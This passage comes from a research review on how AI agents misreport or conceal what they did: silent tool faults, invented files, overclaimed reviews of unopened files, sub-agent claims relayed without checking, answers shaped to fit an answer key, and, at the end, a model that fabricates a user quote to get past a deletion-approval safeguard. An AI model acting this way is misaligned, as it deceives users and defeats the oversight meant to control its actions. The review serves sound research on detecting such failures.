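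They next asked Llama-3.1-70B to answer a question and then say whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. When they asked it to think of a food and started its answer with "Haggis is", the model usually reported a prefill. These reports almost disappeared when the researchers replaced the model's stored activations for the question with those for a request to describe haggis. If the model had freely chosen another food, the same replacement could make it report a prefill that had never happened.

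Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret this as a comparison between the answer and a stored intention, as in the "bread" experiment. A simpler explanation is that the replacement may have changed which question the model thought it was answering, and an answer about pizza looks out of place after a request to describe haggis. The model would then be checking whether the answer fits the question, as any reader could. This does not explain why it was suspicious of haggis before the replacement, when haggis was a good answer, so the model probably also uses some knowledge of what it would have chosen.

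The replacement still changed the report when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model began to assess that answer, so the model seems to make the comparison only when it has to answer the question. The part of the replacement that lay along the directions for surprise and entropy did not change the report, while the rest reproduced the whole effect. The explicit report of a prefill thus uses a different mechanism from the one that lowers entropy on the model's own text.

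Earlier work fits this separation. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes a vector that Ackerman and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B and could use to make the model claim or deny authorship of almost any text. How predictable a text was to that model had little bearing on whether the model would claim it. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) also found that a classifier could use a model's activations to separate the model's own news summaries from human ones. A developer with access to a model's probabilities or activations may therefore learn more about authorship from them than from the model's answer. However, the experiments on entropy used older models and simple prompts, and nobody knows how the signal behaves when an agent's own words alternate with long tool results.

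### Comparison with people, and the limits of text

Most animals have a way of marking their own actions. Li and colleagues describe how the nervous system sends a signal along with a movement so that it can process the resulting sensations differently, which is why you cannot tickle yourself. On the standard account of speech, a copy of the command to speak produces a prediction of what you will hear, and you treat the words as yours if the sound matches that prediction.

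The "bread" experiment suggests that models make a similar comparison. But a person's brain issues the command only when the person speaks, whereas a model predicts its next words whether or not anyone uses the prediction. The prediction is therefore no evidence that the model acted.

People may monitor their own speech less strictly than the standard account implies. *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring* describes a way to test this, in which people say one word while headphones play their own voice saying another. The standard account predicts that they will attribute the word they hear to an outside source. The paper instead proposes that people rely partly on hearing themselves to know what they have said. If so, a convincing recording could mislead a speaker much as a swapped photograph misled participants in the choice-blindness experiments.

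All the tests on models used text that the model could read and judge. When the import tool dropped payment records, it left no text in the orchestrator's turn for the orchestrator to accept or disown. If the sub-agent and the orchestrator run on the same model, style gives no clue to which of them wrote a message. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem when they tested a Claude model by leaving out transcripts from other Claude models, which were too similar. In a real system, the harness can record which model and which run produced each message, so the model doesn't have to recognise its own style.

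## Controlled tests of agents that use tools and sub-agents

In the payments repair, the import tool dropped some records but returned "import completed", so the orchestrator received no error. Researchers can set up such situations and compare what an agent says with what they know happened. In some of these tests, the relevant fact never reached the agent. In others, the fact was in the agent's context, but its report left it out or contradicted it.

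### Tools that return wrong results without an error

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) made tools fail in the middle of a task. The 24 tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, in which agents operate simulated file systems, trading accounts, travel bookings and similar services. Software between the agent and its tools caused at most one fault per trial. Timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters produced error messages. The fourth type of fault, silent corruption, let the call succeed but altered the result, for example by changing a number by 20 to 60 percent or dropping an item from a list. Later calls worked normally.

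Kraishan analysed 1,694 of 1,920 trials with six models, excluding those in which the planned fault never occurred. Another model, which was not told whether there had been a fault, read the tool call, its result and the agent's next message, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It agreed with a human reader on 86% of the 92 trials that both judged.

| What the tool returned | Agent treated the result as a problem |
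|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A correct result, with no fault | 26.8% |

Agents reported problems in 26.8% of the trials where the call had worked, so some of their reports after a corrupted value were probably coincidental. If they would have reported a problem in the same share of corrupted trials anyway, the wrong value prompted a report in only about 44% of the remaining corrupted trials.

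The detection rates for the three faults with error messages were within one percentage point of each other, although one fault called for a retry and another for a new plan. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message and not to the content of the result. Timing does not explain the gap in detection between timeouts and corruption, because both typically occurred at the same step.

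An agent can miss a corrupted value without being dishonest or careless. Some corrupted values contradict other information in the context, as when a fuel level exceeds the tank's capacity. But a share price that is 30% too high may look normal, and an agent with nothing to compare it to cannot report the error. The study does not separate these cases, so it does not show how many of the missed faults a more careful agent could have caught.

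Corruption damaged what agents said more than what they did. In 60.4% of corrupted trials, the simulated services ended in the same state as in a separate fault-free run, which is close to the 63.3% rate at which two fault-free runs matched each other. Kraishan points out that if an agent reads a wrong value but never writes it anywhere, the error affects only what the agent tells the user. A test that checks only the final state would miss such an error.

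The study tested two versions from each of three model families (Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen), one that reasons at length before acting and one that does not. The reasoning versions noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both versions recovered from faults about equally often. Three pairs are too few for a general conclusion about reasoning, and only the Qwen pair differed clearly in both noticing faults and changing the next action. Kraishan also told the Claude pair to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. With this instruction they detected 59.6% of corrupted values, compared with 60.6% without it.

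A different instruction worked much better in a simpler test. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash questions that only a tool could answer, such as the balance of a fictional bank account. They forced it to call the tool and made sure the result was unusable. They counted a response as dishonest if it gave a value anyway, without a warning, or made up a reason for not giving one, such as a privacy policy. With a typical business prompt, 14.1% of the responses to 688 questions were dishonest. The rate was 0% when the tool returned an error and 45.3% when it returned the status "ok" and a placeholder reading "[REDACTED]".

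Sethi and colleagues then required the model to begin each answer with a line stating whether the retrieval had worked, and dishonest responses fell to 0.87%. They think this helped because the requirement included failure as an outcome the model could report. They also examined the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks and found that none included instructions for what to do when a tool fails.

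The two instructions probably had different effects because the models had different evidence. Sethi and colleagues' model could see that the value was missing, garbled or out of date and only had to say so, whereas Kraishan's agents had to suspect a result that looked normal. The 14.1% includes answers that repeated garbled text as the account balance, which a reader would notice.

Silent failures also occur in real tools. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) looked for them in ToolUniverse, a platform that connects agents to scientific databases. The agent sends a request to a *wrapper*, code that translates the request and passes it to the database's API, the interface the database offers to other programs. Information can get lost at each step. Two of the researchers checked 198 suspected failures in 15 databases and confirmed 91. Of these,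 52 arose in the API and 25 in the wrapper.

One of these databases, AMPSphere, covers peptides that may kill microbes. Its website shows how likely each peptide is to work, but its API leaves this out, so an agent that looks up a peptide gets a valid record with no sign that anything is missing. In another case, the wrapper for ClinVar, which collects laboratories' interpretations of genetic variants, dropped the field showing which submissions count towards the overall classification. The agent itself caused a few failures, for instance by describing a precisely defined statistical score it had received as a general measure of confidence.

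The researchers tested for failures they already suspected, so 91 out of 198 is not a failure rate for ordinary use. The location of the failures is more informative. At least 77 of the 91 happened before the result reached the agent.

### Errors that agents saw and did not report

Other experiments block a task openly, so that the agent has a record of the failure. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks that could not be completed as instructed. They define "upward deception" as a final report that indicates more success than the record of the run does. This definition does not require intent to deceive.

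| Obstacle | Runs that concealed it (average of 11 models) |
|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file is broken | 62.5% |
| The file does not contain the needed information | 76.4% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is next to it | 53.6% |
| There is no tool for downloading the file | 72.1% |
| The file to be downloaded does not exist | 60.7% |

In the third row, the agent answered from the similar file without mentioning the switch. In the last two rows, agents sometimes wrote the missing document and saved it under the requested name. In 22% of runs with no download tool and 45% of runs with a nonexistent file, they did this without any hint that the document was invented. GPT-5 also wrote such files but consistently labelled them as synthetic when the original did not exist, so Guo and colleagues counted those runs as honest. When the reading tool was broken, GPT-5 concealed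 the problem in 62.5% of runs.

The logs show that the agents often had the relevant information. In one run, an agent searched for a dose of Xarelto, a blood thinner, and its log recorded "Dose found: None". The agent then chose a specific dose and gave a plausible explanation for it.

This seems to conflict with the other two studies, in which agents nearly always acknowledged explicit errors. One difference is that Kraishan looked at the agent's next message, while Guo and colleagues looked at its final answer. An agent can acknowledge an error when it occurs and still leave it out of the final answer. Many of Guo and colleagues' tasks also required a fixed format, such as one option from a list, with no obvious place for a warning. When they dropped this requirement for three of the models, concealment fell from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. In another test, telling the same models not to guess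 and to report anything unusual lowered concealment from 64–83% to 25–50%. The format and the lack of an explicit instruction explain much of the concealment, but not all of it. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

Agents also falsely report success on tasks that nobody has sabotaged. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares agents' claims of completion with the final state of the system they worked on. In tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, agents claimed success in only 3% of their failures in the telecom tasks but in 45% to 48% in some others. The rate was 75.8% for coding agents that gave an explicit verdict on their own work in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest rate on tau2-bench, 79%, and often argued in its written reasoning that the task was complete instead of checking. Some of these agents may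 never have seen evidence of their failure, but they could have looked for it before claiming success.

### Files that agents never opened

An agent's tool calls also show what it did not do. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact in OverclaimBench, a benchmark in which an agent reviews a collection of files and writes a short brief. The paper defines an *overclaim* as a report of work that the agent's transcript shows it did not do.

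The five tasks are a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of cloud infrastructure (100 files), a decision on whether to release a payments service (221 files), a check of mathematical proofs (240 files) and a plan based on a software team's backlog (519 files). The prompt asks the agent to explain how it scoped its review. The researchers did not break any tools, and each task's files fit in the context window of every company-run model tested. They ran twelve models 20 times on each task, using the makers' command-line software for the eight company-run models. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

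To measure coverage, Smyth and colleagues identified every line of text that occurs in only one file. They counted a file as "touched" if at least one of its unique lines appeared in a tool result that the model could read. Seeing the file's name was not enough. This standard is generous because an agent gets credit for a long file after seeing one line. Only 19.3% of runs read every unique line.

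If a run had left any file untouched, a judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the agent's final message and saved report along with a list of the touched and untouched files. It decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it unmentioned or claimed to have read files it had not opened. Smyth and colleagues call the last two outcomes "misleading". They had the judge assess each of these runs eight times, and it gave the same verdict every time for 91% of them. Most disagreements were over whether a misleading report had overclaimed or only omitted the gap, so the overall rate of misleading reports is stable. This shows that the judge is consistent, but not that its verdicts are correct.

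Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. Of the reports on those runs, 52.8% claimed a complete review, 27.5% did not mention the gap, and 19.6% admitted it. The first two groups, 80.4% of the reports, were misleading. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or claimed a complete review, while Grok-4.6 claimed a complete review in 10% of its reports on incomplete runs and did not mention the gap in 66%.

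In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Other reports were misleading but contained no false statements. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had never opened 85 of them. Compiling a file does not put its contents in the model's context. By contrast, in one proof review, Opus 5 told the user that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and described the unread ones as the main gap in its report.

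Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each collection, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. They counted how often each type of review missed these defects.

| Type of review | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, gap not mentioned | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, claimed to be complete | 58.2% |
| Incomplete, gap admitted | 76.8% |

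Agents miss defects mainly because they have not read the evidence. They reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had appeared in their context, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Overclaiming does not cause the misses, since the reviews that admitted a gap missed the most, but it does harm by giving the reader no reason to look further.

An agent may read a file without checking it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked for the usual sign-off. In some runs, the model approved the proof, claimed to have checked every line, and restated the faulty step correctly without noting the change. They suggest that the model may reconstruct a familiar argument from memory instead of examining the one it was given. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson's participants gave plausible reasons instead of remembered ones.

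These tests come closer than the tool-fault studies to measuring the misuse of an available record, but the context does not state which files are unopened. The model has to work that out by comparing the list of files with its own tool calls. Some overclaims may therefore result from a failure to check, and Smyth and colleagues make no claim about intent. A failure to check is a less convincing explanation when a model claims 240 files after opening one. The researchers made the collections demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaims, so the rates do not apply to agent work in general.

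### Reviews that used sub-agents

Smyth and colleagues tested in a separate experiment whether delegation makes reports more accurate. Three Claude and three GPT models did each of five tasks 20 times under each of two instructions, for a total of 1,200 runs. One instruction told the agent to delegate substantial parts of the review to sub-agents and combine their findings itself. The other told it to do all the work alone. Every agent followed the instruction it was given.

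Delegating to sub-agents made the reviews more thorough. The average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of unique lines read rose from 67.0% to 87.3%. Each cell below gives the figure for agents working alone, then the figure with sub-agents.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Share of incomplete reviews that misled | Planted defects reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74 → 57 | 60.8% → 84.2% | 27.7% → 53.7% |
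| Claude Opus 5 | 28 → 6 | 75.0% → 83.3% | 69.7% → 95.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57 → 22 | 64.9% → 100% | 54.7% → 75.7% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 61 → 22 | 95.1% → 90.9% | 44.7% → 58.7% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 75 → 64 | 93.3% → 100% | 41.3% → 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 47 → 24 | 95.7% → 100% | 61.7% → 82.7% |
| All six | 342 → 195 | 80.7% → 93.8% | 49.9% → 69.6% |

When a delegated review remained incomplete, the report concealed the gap in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. Explicit overclaims fell from 60.5% to 50.3% of incomplete reviews, but unmentioned gaps rose from about 20% to about 44%.

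A user would still have received fewer misleading reports, because fewer reviews were incomplete. The percentages work out to 276 misleading reports in the 600 solo runs and 183 in the 600 delegated runs. Among reports that mentioned no gap, 52% of the solo ones came from incomplete reviews, compared with 31% of the delegated ones. But only 12 delegated reports mentioned a gap, compared with 66 solo reports, so users were seldom warned when a delegated review was incomplete.

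The higher rate of misleading reports does not prove that delegation makes a model less candid. Delegation reduced the number of incomplete reviews, and the reviews that were still incomplete may have been unusual in other ways. Opus 5's figure with sub-agents is also based on only six reviews.

Another problem is that the coverage measure pools everything the orchestrator and its sub-agents read. If no agent opened a file, the responsible sub-agent may have reported the gap, not mentioned it or falsely reported reading everything. The orchestrator had a record of the gap only in the first case. In the other two, it passed on an omission or a false report. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

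Some agents did explain what their reports were based on. In an infrastructure review from the main study, Fable 5 listed which parts it had read itself and which it had delegated, and said it had independently checked the sub-agent's major findings.

### Teams of agents

Agents tend to accept what other agents tell them. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs in which each agent worked for a different person or organisation and had its own private files. They found no case in which an agent fetched a document again or repeated a query to test another agent's factual claim.

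In one legal task, the lead agent reported that an expert's report and a sales spreadsheet had not been provided. Other agents had both documents, but the lead had never contacted them. It had no access to the documents, but it could have accurately written that it had not asked for them. In a contract negotiation, another agent reported "Approved and filed", but its lead could find no record of the approval where it should have been. Shekkizhar and colleagues note that an outsider cannot tell a mistaken "not provided" from a deliberate lie without the logs. They aimed to classify failures, partly with automated tagging, so they do not estimate how common each type is.

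An orchestrator may receive contradictory evidence and not act on it. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), Mao, Qian and colleagues tested orchestrators on a security benchmark where one of four sub-agents had a harmful goal. When another sub-agent contradicted the harmful one, the orchestrators still followed the harmful sub-agent's response in 72% of cases.

A fact can also go unreported because every agent treats reporting it as someone else's job. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*, and it may explain why a bystander in a crowd is less likely to help than one who is alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for it in teams of nine Claude agents, with one manager and eight programmers. The programmers could not message each other. Each team built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening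 reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000, but it was impossible to do both.

To save money, teams missed more sepsis cases than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases the program caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 1 point for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's behaviour on its own, or in a team on one task, therefore poorly predicted its behaviour in a team on another task.

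To find out where the sepsis teams went wrong, Srinivasan and colleagues used another model to check the transcripts for whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed harm to patients, or tried to fix it. The harm won't appear in any log if no agent runs the complete program. If one programmer notices the harm but leaves it to the others, it is on record, but the manager may never hear of it.

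Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The gap shrank to 17 points once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program and noticed harm, and to 4 points once they also accounted for attempted fixes. More of the gap therefore seems to come from how agents responded to harm they noticed than from failing to notice it. This is a statistical association, and it was much weaker in the recommender task. The scores measure the finished programs, not what the manager told the user, so the study shows how information about harm can get lost in a team but not how often the final report omits it.

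The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work, and to make one programmer responsible for the whole system's safety, with permission to change any file. Group chats and code review between agents did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so other models may respond differently.

### A test that is still missing

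No published test seems to isolate the situation in the payments repair, where a user asks an orchestrator about a sub-agent's action that was missing from every summary the orchestrator received. Such omissions are easy to produce. *Context Cartography* (2026) examines a design in which the user has no setting to control how much sub-agents leave out of their summaries. *AOrchestra* (2026) describes a system that creates sub-agents automatically and uses a separate prompt to instruct a model to reduce the record of a sub-agent's work to between five and ten bullet points. The model is told to cover problems as well as progress, but a disabled test would appear only if the model identified it as a problem and included it in the list.

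The existing studies each cover part of this situation. Kraishan hid facts about tool results from agents. Smyth and colleagues studied reports on delegated work but did not separate what the orchestrator had been told from what its sub-agents had read. Mao and colleagues varied how many sub-agents the orchestrator had to consult, which separates evidence it never received from evidence it overrode. However, they studied the orchestrator's actions rather than its answers to a user's questions.

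A direct experiment could use several versions of the same job. The sub-agent would disable the failing test in some versions and repair the code in others. In its summary, it would either describe what it had done or state only that all tests pass. The researchers would then ask the orchestrator whether any sub-agent had disabled a test. A "no" would be a misreport if the sub-agent had disclosed disabling the test, and a guess if it had reported only that all tests pass. The researchers could count how often the orchestrator said it could not tell. They could also give it access to the test file in half the runs, to see whether it checks the file before answering.

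## Studies of real work sessions and reports from AI companies

Measuring how often agents misreport in everyday work requires records of people using agents on their own projects. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) describes a growing collection of such records. Developers with public code install a logging tool, Entire.io, and agree to publish the logs, which contain their prompts, the agent's messages and its tool calls. By September 2026 the dataset held almost 18,000 sessions, about 69% of them with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

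In 48% of the Claude Code sessions, the agent handed at least one task to a sub-agent, as in the payments repair. In 41% of all sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that went into the project, so the developer may have known little about that code beyond what the agent reported.

### Reports that developers disputed

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026. Of these, 5,785 came from SWE-chat, and the rest were chat histories that developers had published with another tool, SpecStory. GPT-5.4 searched each session for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass discarded almost half of the candidates for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

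In 22.6% of the episodes, the agent misreported its own work. Only breaking an explicit instruction (38.3%) and misunderstanding the request (27.0%) were more common. Typically the agent said too early that a feature worked or an upload had succeeded, and the developer corrected it.

These are percentages of complaints, so they do not show how often reports are wrong. The data leave out false reports that nobody noticed and cases where a developer fixed the problem without complaining. GPT-5.4 could not determine from the logs what caused about half of the misreports. Tang and colleagues also merged each sub-agent's output into its parent's turn, so their results do not show whether an orchestrator repeated a sub-agent's false claim or made up its own.

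Developers objected less often as time went on, but misreports made up a growing share of their objections. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code and confident announcements of completion, while honest reporting is harder to measure. The trend is weak evidence for this, because the share can also grow when other problems, such as faulty code, become rarer. When the researchers analysed agents in code editors and command-line agents separately, the increase was not statistically significant in either group. Misreports were a larger share of objections to command-line agents (26.7%, against 20.4% for agents in editors), and command-line agents became more common in the later months, which could explain part of the rise.

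Agents rarely correct problems without being asked. Only 9.3% of all episodes, which included misreports and other problems, were visibly resolved in the conversation. The agent corrected itself unprompted in 3% of those resolved episodes.

### How much a final report leaves out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, did not wait for a developer to object. They took an earlier release of SWE-chat, with 5,851 sessions, and compared the agent's final message with the log of its tool calls. A model split each final message into separate claims, which the researchers then matched to logged actions. Their *omission* measure is the share of actions that no claim refers to:

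omission = 1 − (actions matched by a claim ÷ actions in the log)

Suppose the agent repairing the refund code plans to read the code, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files, edits the code, edits the test file to disable a failing test, and never runs anything. It then reports, "I fixed the refund code and ran the tests." Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich translate the plan, the record of actions and the report into broad types of action.

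| Record | Steps |
|---|---|
| Plan | READ, WRITE, EXECUTE |
| Log | READ, READ, WRITE, WRITE |
| Report | WRITE, EXECUTE |

The claim about fixing the code matches one edit, but the claim about running the tests matches no action. The report therefore mentions one action in four, so its omission is 0.75.

Across 5,115 real sessions, reports left out an average of 90.6% of the agent's actions. In a related test, a model read only the report and tried to list the types of action the agent had taken. Its lists scored 0.20 on average, where 1 would be a perfect reconstruction of the log.

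Both figures mostly reflect how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Each claim can match only one action, even if it accurately describes several, as in "I updated seven files". Such a report therefore cannot have an omission score below 0.93. The reconstruction test has a similar problem, since a list of four correct actions out of 59 would score only 0.13.

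A report can be short without being dishonest. Few developers want to read about every file an agent opened, and a report that left out all the searches but mentioned the disabled test would serve the company well. The omission measure gives a missing search the same weight as a missing disabled test. Of the 355,942 actions in the logs, 1,148 looked like commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. An omission rate for those commands alone would better show whether reports leave out what matters.

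The omission rate was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a high rate isn't much of a warning sign either.

### Drift towards the plan

In the example, the false part of the report, "ran the tests", comes from the plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for this pattern with a measure they call *repair*:

repair = C(report, plan) − C(report, log)

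Here C is the share of the report's steps that also appear, in the same order, in the other record. Both steps of the example report are in the plan, so the first term is 1. Only WRITE is in the log, so the second term is 0.5 and the repair score is 0.5. If the agent had reported both edits instead, the terms would be 0.5 and 1, and the score would be −0.5. A positive score means the report matches the plan more closely than it matches the log.

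Among the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median score was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more closely than the log. But scores tended to rise as the work departed further from the plan, with a correlation of 0.55. When agents had departed furthest, their reports usually did resemble the plan more closely.

Part of this relationship follows from the definitions. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so whatever the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log, and the repair score cannot be above zero. The more planned steps are missing from the log, the higher the score can go. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich adjusted for the lengths of the three records, but that does not remove this effect. The high scores are still somewhat informative, because an agent that abandoned its plan could have written a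 report that followed the log. However, the scores are coarse because there are six types of action and about four claims per report, and the researchers do not take them as evidence of intent or of false statements about results.

If the drift is real, one possible cause is that an agent loses the output of its commands to compaction and may fill in what is missing based on what it had set out to do. The study did not test this.

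### A measure that failed its check

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims had no support in the log. Simple rules settled 45% of the claims, and a language model judged most of the others. To check the model, they hand-coded 99 of the claims it had judged, without seeing its verdicts.

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| **Hand coding: supported** | 29 | 7 |
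| **Hand coding: unsupported** | 37 | 26 |

The model accepted 66 claims, while the hand coding accepted only 36. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.185, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In 37 of the 44 disagreements, the model accepted a claim that the hand coding rejected. The full analysis had found 35.3% of claims unsupported, but after this result the researchers concluded only that the true share is probably higher. Other studies that use a model to judge agents' reports could also be too favourable to the agents, unless people have checked the verdicts.

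Some of the hand-coded claims plainly did not match the agents' logs. One agent reported "All tests pass" when its only commands had searched the text of the test files. Another reported that it had created a *pull request*, a proposal to merge changes into a project, but its log contained no command that would create one.

### Unsupported claims in ordinary reports

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the best estimate of how often ordinary reports go wrong. The researchers randomly sampled 500 SWE-chat sessions and took one report from each where possible, which gave them 435 usable reports. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the result. They labelled a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the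 records established, but not merely because a test was missing.

Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and 100 of those contained two or more. Reports made about six checkable claims on average, so a report with one unfaithful claim may be otherwise mostly accurate. They left some claims unresolved for lack of evidence, and any false claims among these are not in the total.

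The method is also unlikely to catch errors that left no record. In the payments repair, it would count "the import completed" as faithful because the tool had returned those words. The 37% is therefore mostly reports that claimed more than the session's records supported. The agent had normally read those records, unless compaction had removed them or they belonged to a sub-agent.

Yang and colleagues used a different set of cases to find out what kinds of error agents make. They started with 1,221 of the misreports Tang and colleagues had identified, and kept those in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. They classified 339 claims from these cases.

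| Type of error | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", after the agent had sent its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | 14 items on a to-do list that had ten |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | A possible cause of silent audio, stated as fact |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | A fix "already on that PR", which had merged before the fix existed |

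A claim can belong to more than one type. Only 13 of the 339 claims (3.8%) were wrong about whether or when an action took place or what it had changed. In many of the others, the agent had done real work but exaggerated what it achieved. For example, the agent that sent its changes to the wrong repository had first passed 225 tests.

These proportions may be quite different among errors that nobody noticed. A false claim could enter the collection only if a user spotted it and objected, the agent conceded, and the records could settle the matter. A developer soon notices that a page still crashes, but has little reason to notice that an agent skipped half the files in a review or disabled a test. Tang and colleagues also defined their category as misreporting the status of the work, such as its success, so overstated success was bound to be prominent. The 69.3% therefore describes errors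 that users caught and agents admitted, and we can't infer from it what was wrong with the 162 reports from the random sample.

The individual cases show how the reporter came to lack a fact or lose it. One agent ran a program that checks code for errors, but filtered the output to show only lines containing "Checked". It saw that the program had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error and showed that the same line can appear alongside error messages, which the agent's filter would have hidden. But the agent had a record of the filter, so it could have said that it had seen only part of the output.

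In the silent audio case, a delegated assessment suggested that one component might not be receiving sound. The agent that wrote the final report received this careful wording but dropped it, stating that the component "doesn't carry audio data".

Once a user challenged a misreport, dealing with it took a median of three more user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. Some cases took far longer, which raised the averages to 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 18% in other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was probably annoyance at software that didn't work.

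The three studies all indicate that agents overstate what they have achieved, but their findings are not independent because all three use SWE-chat, and Yang and colleagues built their classification from annotations by Tang and colleagues. Only the SpecStory sessions come from another source. Claude Code accounts for 83% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed. The developers are early adopters who work on public code, and sessions whose results they abandoned may never have entered the dataset. The controlled tests, including OverclaimBench, are better independent support because they used different tasks and recorded what the agents did.

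### What AI companies disclose

A company can examine its model's private reasoning, which public logs often omit or shorten, so it can sometimes establish that the model had the relevant fact and misreported it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety and capability report published with the model in July, describes a case in which the model was answering a multiple-choice finance question. In its private reasoning, the model calculated 3,300, which was not among the options. It tried to guess which option the answer key would contain and decided to leave out a subtotal that would have exposed the mismatch. It then presented about 3,600 as the result of its calculation.

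Anthropic found misleading accounts at least this serious in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. This figure is compatible with the 37% that Yang and colleagues found. A single work session can contain hundreds of outputs, and Anthropic counted only serious cases that its automated monitoring detected, while Yang and colleagues counted any unsupported claim in a final report.

Anthropic also used Claude models to review summaries of roughly 1.5 million training episodes. The clearest problem was final answers that were more confident than the model's reasoning justified. In a puzzle about folding a cube, the model chose B because it reasoned that B was the typical answer. In its reply, it claimed that only one option kept the diagonals consistent at the edges, though it had never done that analysis. In other episodes, the model invented the output of commands it had not run. People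 who tried early versions of Opus 5 at work also complained of unsupported claims, often followed by "theatrical retractions".

Smyth and colleagues quote the card's statement that Opus 5 can pass on sub-agents' claims unverified. That statement originated in a review by another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had asked to compare a draft of the card's alignment section with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 pointed out that the draft did not discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents, and referred to internal reports and preliminary measurements of the problem. Anthropic published the review, called it broadly reasonable and promised to cover settings where a model directs other agents in future assessments. The card confirms that the problem exists but does not give a rate.

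Anthropic's later *System Card* (September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It reports that Mythos 5.1 falsely claims to have completed a task less often than earlier Claude models. This finding comes from an automated audit in which one model puts the tested model through simulated situations and another scores its behaviour. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, and do not show how often a real user would receive a false claim. Anthropic acknowledges that the audit has relatively little coverage of very long tasks and of situations with several agents. An orchestrator is most likely to lack a record of what was done under those conditions, so the improvement may not extend to them.

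The September card also describes incidents from Anthropic's own use of Fable 5.1. In one, a safeguard required the user's explicit approval before a destructive operation. The model satisfied it by quoting the user as asking it to bypass the limit on deletions. The user had sent an approval message but had never written those words. Anyone who later read the approval record would have seen apparent proof of the user's consent that the model had written itself.

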